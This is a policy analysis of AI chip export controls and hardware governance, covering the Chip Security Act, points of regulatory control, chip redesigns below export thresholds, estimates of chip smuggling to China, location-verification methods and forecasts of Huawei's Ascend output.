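Owners who keep their old chips would have no new duties, even if they moved them to another building in the same country. Renting out computing time probably wouldn't create any either, since the chips stay with their owner. The rule would therefore reach old chips abroad only as fast as they change hands, and only if second-hand sellers know about it and obey it. The Commerce Department would also have to decide who is responsible for compliance, since the bill asks it to consult on that.

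### Why Nvidia alone is not enough

Lawmakers and journalists mostly discuss the Act as a rule for Nvidia, whose products provided 63% of the world's AI computing power in the January 2026 count. If Nvidia's share of sales stayed the same, a mandate limited to Nvidia would leave at least 37% of new chips ungoverned. It would also give buyers a reason to choose a competitor.

Google is the largest of these competitors. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which was about a fifth of the market if total sales had grown 2.5-fold from 3.9 million H100e a year earlier. Google used to keep nearly all its TPUs in its own data centres and rent out time on them. It now also supplies them to others, and Broadcom said in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems.

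Such deals make it harder to say who the maker is. Google designs the TPU with Broadcom's help, TSMC fabricates it, and Broadcom may deliver the finished system to the customer. If Broadcom does, a law that put the duty on "the seller" would bind it. When Google installs the same chip in its own building, that law might bind nobody, unless Broadcom's delivery to Google also counted as a sale. The Chip Security Act avoids this problem by attaching the duty to the chip's movement, but only for chips abroad.

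Amazon's Trainium chips account for another 10% of the computing power in the January count and mostly stay in Amazon's data centres. AMD, with 6%, sells to outside customers as Nvidia does, so almost any rule for Nvidia could also cover AMD. Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips for their own use.

It is easy to overlook smaller designers such as Cerebras and Tenstorrent in the United States, Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea, Preferred Networks in Japan, and Graphcore in Britain, owned by Japan's SoftBank. Their sales are tiny compared with Nvidia's, but exempting them from the rule would give them new customers who want ungoverned chips.

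American law doesn't always reach foreign chip makers. The United States can apply its export rules to foreign-made chips produced with American technology, but for AI chips it does so mainly when they are going to China or other restricted destinations. A Korean company's sale of its own chips to a data centre in Malaysia may fall outside those rules, so binding that company would require South Korea's help.

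### Five places to apply a rule

Exports are only one point at which a government can require a mechanism. The table compares five such points, using shares of computing power from Epoch AI's counts. The percentages are rough upper limits and assume that everyone complies.

| Point of control | Maximum reach | Which makers escape | How redesign could help an evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 69% (Nvidia and AMD) | Google and Amazon, for chips they keep; foreign makers | Buy more chips that are each below the threshold |
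| Export, re-export or transfer abroad | 18% | All makers, for chips used in the United States; foreign makers outside American law | The same |
| Import into the United States | 72% | All makers, for chips used elsewhere; makers that finish chips in America | The same, or import unfinished parts |
| Operation in an American data centre | 72%, including old chips | All makers, for chips used elsewhere | Little, if the threshold applies to the whole site |
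| Manufacture at TSMC or the memory makers | About 96% of new chips | Makers with other suppliers, mainly in China | Split a chip into several small dies, or avoid high-bandwidth memory |

A duty triggered by sale is the simplest to explain, but it misses chips that a hyperscaler designs and keeps. Lawmakers could cover those chips by making the duty apply when a chip first goes into service.

An **import** rule would cover most chips in American data centres, including TPUs and Trainium chips, because the main packaging plants are in Taiwan. Combined with the Chip Security Act, it could cover about 90% of the world's new AI computing power. But customs officers would have to look inside servers to find most of the GPUs. The rule would also cover a smaller share of chips as more production moves to the United States. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and if American plants package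 them too, those chips would not have to be imported.

The United States has already sorted imported chips by performance. In January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on a narrow range of AI chips, defined by processing speed and memory bandwidth.

**Operation** is the only one of the five that reaches chips already in use without waiting for someone to sell or move them. A government could require any data centre above a certain size to run approved mechanisms or accept inspections, whoever made its chips. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s works this way, since it adds up all the chips in a group. Using weaker chips doesn't help an operator if the total stays the same, but the operator can try to split a large site into several small ones. However, each government can regulate only the data centres on its own territory.

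A rule applied at **manufacture** would have the widest reach while involving the fewest companies. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for their leading chips. TSMC could refuse to make a powerful chip unless a regulator had approved its security features. This would also cover small American and foreign designers, except those that use another foundry, such as Samsung's.

A foundry can check that a chip's design includes a security module, but not whether the finished chip's owner has installed the right software. Control at TSMC would therefore work much better for a licence built into the hardware than for today's location checks. The June version of the Act, however, exempts companies that only fabricate chips and doesn't call for physical changes to the chips.

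SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and could likewise supply it only for approved designs. This rule would miss chips that don't need that memory, including Cerebras's chips, which store data on the chip itself, and gaming cards, which use a cheaper kind of memory. The rule would work best as a check on TSMC's records, since a designer would have to deceive both TSMC and the memory maker.

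Taiwan and South Korea would have to cooperate, or the United States would have to use its control over chip-making technology to force their companies to comply. The two governments might agree to measures against smuggling to China but refuse to help the United States control chips that their own companies buy. For a rule that has to work soon, I would use operation rules in the countries with most of the data centres and export rules for the rest.

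### Redesigning below the threshold

Any rule for powerful chips has to define "powerful", and makers can design chips that fall outside the definition. The export-control list multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The Google TPUs that Broadcom now ships are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so they would score nearly 40,000. They therefore fall outside an export rule because of where they are, not because they are too slow.

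The first version of the list, from October 2022, covered only chips with both high computing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's computing speed but slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later the United States dropped the test for links and added one for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The list now includes data-centre chips that score at least 2,400 and have a density of at least 1.6, and those that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 3.2. The density test stops makers from replacing one large chip with several small ones that each score below 4,800.

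Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both limits. Its density is so low because the chip uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the computing power switched off. Its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is good at answering users' requests. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell H20s to China anyway.

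An evader could still train a large model on such chips. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would take about 195,000 H20s, compared with 29,000 H100s. Needing nearly seven times as many chips makes a secret project more expensive and easier to notice, so the threshold helps even when makers stay just below it.

The Act's coverage of "substantially similar" products might allow the Commerce Department to include a chip like the H20 without setting a new threshold. That would discourage small changes made only to avoid the rule, but it would also make it harder for honest designers to know in advance whether their chip was covered. The Act exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres, so a maker could sell a powerful workstation card that buyers then put in servers, as they have done with gaming cards.

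Counting transistors leaves makers less room to design around a rule. Since January 2025, American rules have presumed that a chip made with 16-nanometre or finer technology is a controlled AI chip unless an approved designer vouches for it or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H20 has the same 80 billion transistors as the H100, because those Nvidia switched off still count. A designer could divide the transistors among several dies, but the packaging company that joins them can count the total. This test would also catch large chips that have nothing to do with AI, so it is better used to flag chips for further checks than to settle which ones are AI chips.

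### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that tracking was "potentially infeasible" has become harder to defend. In the November interview about Nvidia's private view, Representative Foster recalled Nvidia's staff reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. A co-sponsor's recollection is weak evidence on its own, but less than three weeks later Nvidia decided to require foreign neoclouds to use location software, which is much better evidence that it can do at least basic tracking.

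The basic version has limits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is easily accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, as the Act requires, but not to show which of two neighbouring data centres has the chips. Nvidia's success also doesn't show that a small designer could set up such a system in a year, though a small designer could use audits instead.

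Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it argued that kill switches and backdoors in chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. Supporters can now reply that the June version doesn't call for anything that would limit how a chip works or meaningfully weaken its security. This answers the objection to kill switches, but location software still adds code that attackers might target. The objection would also apply in full to the operating licences that stricter regimes need.

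Supporters also argue that selling chips abroad without checks is the greater risk. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that exporters need confidence that the chips won't reach the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, has since acknowledged the smuggling. According to Mollman, Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

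Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three chip measures, described the aim as tagging every chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it goes to. But the June version only allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman thinks leaving this optional is a mistake because a later treaty could use those records.

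The industry also worries that foreign customers will buy from other suppliers. China's government has attacked the measures too. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the government's reaction to the plan to put them in the defence bill.

The June version would let the Commerce Department waive any of the Act's requirements if the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if the department's other powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rule. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. These conditions are demanding, but they mean that chips from a foreign maker the Act can't reach could eventually lead the United States to release its own makers from the requirements.

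## Tracing smuggled and second-hand chips

Even a rule that binds every chip maker is hard to enforce when officials can't identify who holds a chip. Chips reach these unidentified holders through several kinds of trade, some of them legal.

A company that smuggles new chips orders servers for a use that looks lawful, then sends them to a country forbidden under export rules. Lawful resale is ordinary trade in used equipment, such as a cloud company selling its old servers to a university. Resale can also end in diversion, when a used chip passes through several honest owners before someone ships it to a forbidden destination. Investigators who follow the maker's sales records will then reach the first buyer, who did nothing wrong.

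Much of this trade is a grey market, meaning it operates outside the maker's authorised channels, whether or not local law forbids it. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so sellers there can advertise. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one said its chips came from Malaysia.

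### The known cases

Epoch AI collected allegations of chip diversion to China in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions total about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that computing power.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 | American indictment |
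| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Chips missing from an audit; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore; the chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Nine smaller cases | 18,000 | 18,000 | Indictments, a plea deal and interviews with sellers |

American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. The only deliveries to China they quantify are $510 million of servers in April and May 2025, but they also allege that the buyer had no capacity to store or use most of what it ordered. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that a Bangkok firm called OBON received the servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. A supplier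 could have noticed this before shipping anything. Grunewald sees the same pattern in most of the cases, with suppliers selling a little-known company far more chips than it has any clear use for.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is more disputed. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the American government's request, and found about 86,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many were there. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". A count by someone other than Nvidia would be more convincing. If Nvidia is right, the total for known cases falls by about two-fifths, to 171,000 H100e.

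Newer allegations point the other way. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports an indictment, unsealed in December, that accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers on Megaspeed's behalf. Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that the Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know her. Nobody has established how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases or with the other cases. If there is no overlap, the known cases would cover about 400,000 chips instead of 157,000.

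### Two routes to a total

A smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways.

The diversion route starts from the number of chips in known cases. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations (its middle assumption is that reporting is 80% accurate) and for chips that went missing but never reached China. It then divides by the share of diversion that investigators and journalists have detected, which it estimates at 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. Epoch AI based the 25% partly on research into other hidden crimes, which found detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The figure is much higher than customs interception rates for many illicit goods because it includes shipments discovered afterwards, and because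 catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, most of them handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives a total of 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to 144,000. The full model uses the whole ranges instead of their means and allows for much larger sellers in the spring of 2025, when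 the United States briefly stopped sales of the H20. It gives 700,000 H100e for the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. It estimated that 660,000 H100e were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time.

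The combined interval is narrower than either estimate's own, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates have different causes. They mostly do, since a wrong guess about detection doesn't affect the count of sellers. But five small cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the Supermicro servers may have been among those that reporters saw on sale in China.

### How much depends on the detection rate

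The total for the diversion route depends most on the detection rate. The table shows the total at three rates. The middle column assumes that all 282,000 H100e in the known cases reached China. The last column assumes that 132,500 did, the number needed to reproduce Epoch AI's figure of 530,000 at a detection rate of 25%.

| Share of diversion detected | Total if 282,000 H100e reached China | Total if 132,500 H100e reached China |
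|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 170,000 |

Going from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, and we can't tell from the case files which is right. Other evidence makes the highest and lowest totals in the table unlikely. A total of 2.8 million would equal ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power from all sources, and a total of 170,000 is below the low end of the interval from the resale route.

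A new case can also change the estimate less than expected. If prosecutors uncover a scheme that moved 100,000 H100e in 2025, both the known total and the share of smuggling that has been detected increase. Multiplying the new case by four would be a mistake unless there were reason to think the detection rate was still 25%.

### Comparison with other estimates

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled small front companies that buy from resellers, and working cloud companies that buy directly from server builders or chip makers and pass on some of the chips. As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was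 about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, and sellers can easily advertise chips they don't have.

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it through 2025. The table gives the three estimates in H100e.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
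| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power but only 23% higher in number of chips (466,000 against 378,000). Most of the remaining difference comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the *Financial Times* described as the most sought after, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

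The three estimates share inputs, which weakens the support their agreement provides. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's resale-based estimate uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the error would affect all three, though Epoch AI's diversion-based estimate would be largely unaffected.

### Customs and procurement records

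Customs records can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on court cases or sellers' claims. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. If restricted chips account for all of it, the gap represents about 90,000 H100e at H100 prices, or 186,000 at the B300's price per unit of computing power. That is between 14% and 28% of Epoch AI's central estimate, through Malaysia alone. Smuggling could plausibly produce such a gap, because the sender has to deceive Malaysian officials but the buyer has little to fear from Chinese ones. However, some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips, and countries often record goods in transit differently, so the data are consistent with large-scale smuggling but don't prove it.

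C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) covers purchases by universities under American sanctions.

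These numbers are tiny compared with 660,000. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in public documents, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. Its work is more useful for identifying buyers than for estimating how much they buy.

Seizures are small too. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that officials stopped 72 servers in June, which would contain 576 chips at eight per server. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. In both cases the paperwork described the servers as ordinary components, and they were bound for another Asian destination.

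Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, but no licence to import them. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that the trade ministry was still checking in November whether chips that had entered the country had left. An import licence that recorded serial numbers would have made this much easier. Cooperation between governments has also been poor. Singapore's authorities complained that the United States had given them "limited information or assistance" in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

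These estimates cover only China, but chips reach other countries too. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

### What the smuggled chips could train

Putting Epoch AI's central estimate into the run-size formula, with 40% utilisation for 100 days, gives

660,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

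That is more than twice the 10^27 FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra. Using the low and high ends of the interval gives 1 × 10^27 and 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

No one could have done such a run with these chips. They arrived over two years, range from A100s to B200s, and went to many owners. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer with 300 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so about 98 such buyers would have to pool their chips for one run of 10^26. They would have to move the chips to one site or accept slow links between sites, and each would have to stop its existing work on them.

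Some of the chips are probably much more concentrated. The two largest alleged schemes each involved over 100,000 H100e and may have had few end customers. If a tenth of the central estimate ended up in one data centre, its 66,000 H100e could do two runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. A single user can also use chips that belong to many owners. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

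Scattered chips still help a country's AI industry. A company that uses 300 smuggled H100s to answer users' requests can keep its legal chips for training. The full 660,000 is therefore a reasonable measure of the damage to export controls, which aim to limit a rival's total computing power. The largest cluster matters more for a cap on the size of training runs, but there is no good public estimate of how big it is.

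### The CSET study of location checks

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they considered high-risk. A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but it no longer helps once someone separates it from the chips. Checking every exported chip requires an inexpensive method that works for years.

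In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of the options, *Tracking AI Chips*. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about it. The study requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and it considers five kinds:

- physical inspections
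- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, by satellite positioning, by the networks a chip connects to, or by timing its replies to a ping

Only physical inspections and ping timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning, for example, is far more precise than ping timing, but IAPS had concluded in 2024 that ping timing would be harder to falsify.

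The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would be expected to find per dollar. Physical inspections didn't beat ping timing in any of them, most likely because pings cost little to run. By IAPS's higher estimate, a worldwide network of timing servers would cost $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 per chip if it checked a million chips, however often it checked them. At an assumed $10,000 per foreign inspection, the same money would pay for 1,250 visits a year, and a chip could disappear the day after a visit.

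A result that holds in every simulated scenario still depends on the ranges the researchers chose, but not on getting one uncertain number right. They consider inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. They recommend that the Commerce Department initially accept any method that meets all four criteria. The June version of the Chip Security Act is looser because it would also let officials accept a trusted company's statement that it still has its chips.

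### What location checks can't do

Feldgoise says that ping timing has serious limitations. It produces leads that someone then has to pursue. Suppose a million exported chips have the feature, ordinary faults and lost connections leave 1% of them silent at any time, and smugglers have taken 500. Investigators would face 10,500 silent chips, of which fewer than one in 20 was smuggled. They would do better to look for groups of chips that go silent together. In a data centre with 500 chips, ordinary faults would silence about five, so if all 500 stopped replying in the same week, investigators would have good reason to visit.

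CNAS doubts that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has enough staff and money to pursue the leads it already gets. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice the bureau's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, and a computer in Singapore could then use that key to answer location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, which don't show whether it could tell apart millions of chips of the same model.

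A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to using location checks alone. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their users. A chip that a Chinese company rents there would pass every location check. Rental needs rules on identifying customers, but it doesn't make location checks any worse at finding chips that someone has moved.

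### Chips sold without the feature

Location checks can do almost nothing about the chips already smuggled into China. Even where a firmware update could add the checks, as seems possible for the H100, the chips' current owners have no reason to install it.

The checks can help with older chips still lawfully held abroad by narrowing the search. If 100 companies in a country hold old H100s, and 95 install the update and show that their chips are still there, inspectors can focus on the other five. Some of those five will just have chips that can't run the check, and an inspector can count these in person.

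Owners also need a reason to cooperate. CNAS suggests that the United States could require foreign owners, as a condition of importing chips, to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. If this applied to a company's old chips as well as its new ones, a company that refused the update would lose access to Nvidia's next generation. That would give an honest cloud company a strong reason to install it. A front company that had already sold its chips could not comply, and its failure to do so would be a sign that the chips may have been resold.

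### When cloud companies retire chips

Most smuggling cases so far involve new chips, but many more used ones will soon be available. Large cloud companies commonly hand old servers to specialist contractors, who wipe the data and resell the machines, break them up for parts or shred them. Likely buyers include smaller cloud companies, universities, startups and brokers. A retired H100 still sells for $15,000 or more. There has been little resale market for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips because the two companies have mostly kept them.

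Few AI chips have been retired so far because most are still new. Makers sold roughly 13 million H100e in 2025, about 8 million of them Nvidia's. If owners replaced the Nvidia chips after five years and sold them all, about 8 million H100e would enter the second-hand market in 2030. If 2% of those were diverted, that would be 160,000 H100e, as much as Epoch AI estimates was smuggled to China in all of 2024.

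Higher prices in China will encourage this. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips sold for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, and the mark-up on B300 servers has since grown much larger. By 2030 the retired chips will be well behind the newest ones, so buyers will pay less for them, but they may still be worth smuggling to someone who can't buy better chips.

Several records could help investigators trace a used chip:

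- the maker's record of the first sale, by serial number
- the cloud company's inventory and its contract with the disposal firm
- the disposal firm's list of machines it sold and its certificates for those it destroyed
- the marketplace's or broker's record of the buyer
- export papers, if the chip left the country
- requests for repairs or technical support
- the chip's own signed identity, if it can produce one

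Different companies hold these records, often in different countries, and nobody is required to combine them. The trail is most likely to end when a broker removes the chips from their servers and sells them separately, because the paperwork may list only the server's serial number. A sale inside the United States generally needs no export licence, so the government may have no record of it.

CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip outside the United States. To track used chips, the rule would have to cover sales inside the United States too. The first resale would usually be easy to record, because most sellers would be hyperscalers, which can attach a list of serial numbers to a sale of 100,000 old GPUs. The second and third resales would be much harder to record, because they would be between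 small companies that may not know about the rule. Buyers would have more reason to report if Nvidia provided repairs and firmware updates only to the owner on record, but this would not deter a smuggler who could get repairs elsewhere.

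## Dealing with chips made in China and other rival states

Without Beijing's consent, no outside government can put a governance mechanism in a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. Nvidia chips, even smuggled ones, come from a company that American law can reach. How much Chinese-made chips weaken a hardware governance regime depends on how many China can make and what its developers can do with them.

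### What limits Chinese output

The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, has to print fine layers in several passes on older machines. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead in transistor density through 2030.

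The older machines also lower the yield, which is the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, the yield for a single piece of silicon, or die, is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950.

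Huawei probably shrank the Ascend 950's dies to raise the yield, but the chip became slower. It has about half an H100's peak 8-bit speed, and McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that it is less powerful than the 910C.

SemiAnalysis is optimistic about the supply of dies, calculating that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its capacity for them, and that small gains in yield would add many more. If so, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now.

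The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), the government had signalled the ban for nine months and then gave a month's notice. Huawei and other Chinese companies used the time to buy about 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung. Several Taiwanese firms later found a loophole, reportedly attaching HBM loosely to simple processors that they could export legally, so that buyers in China could remove the memory.

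Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM, and AI Frontiers estimates that the generation CXMT is developing is three to four years behind foreign suppliers.

### How many chips China will make

In September 2026 Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips during the year. The table converts them into H100-equivalents.

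| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

In the same forecast, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100e, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure rises only to 6%.

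Chinese figures roughly fit the forecast. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, puts shipments of data-centre AI chips at about 2 million in the first half of 2026. If half of these were Chinese, in line with *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), Chinese makers shipped about a million chips in those six months. Huawei would account for three-quarters of that if it shipped at an even pace.

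Only 120,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100e use Chinese HBM. To see what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI made these assumptions:

- CXMT increases the silicon wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.
- Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it.
- A smaller supplier, XMC, makes a tenth as much as CXMT, all for Huawei.
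- It takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip.

On these assumptions, Huawei's output stays around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei makes about a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly a hundred million.

The 1% covers only part of what Huawei will make, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips that use other kinds of memory. Chips with other kinds of memory make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's plans through 2029 don't include more of them, but it could change those plans if HBM stays scarce.

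Huawei would have to smuggle an enormous amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to close its gap with Nvidia. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provided, its output would rise to the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

By 2028 the main constraint on Huawei's computing power begins to shift from memory to the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. For 2028 it estimates 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times as much total computing power in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

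In a rough and deliberately optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output for 2028, but at least 12 times what Huawei could make in 2028 using Chinese HBM. The scenario depends on China making 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has enough equipment only through 2026 or 2027. After that, it would need more foreign machines or Chinese replacements.

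### More optimistic forecasts and Huawei's plans

McGuire, who supports export controls, tested that position with very generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output was only 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's in those years. The 2025 figure was twice the highest public estimate at the time, but it equals Epoch AI's current estimate, so the assumptions deserve to be taken seriously. Four million Ascend 950s in 2027 would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, twice what Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM in 2028.

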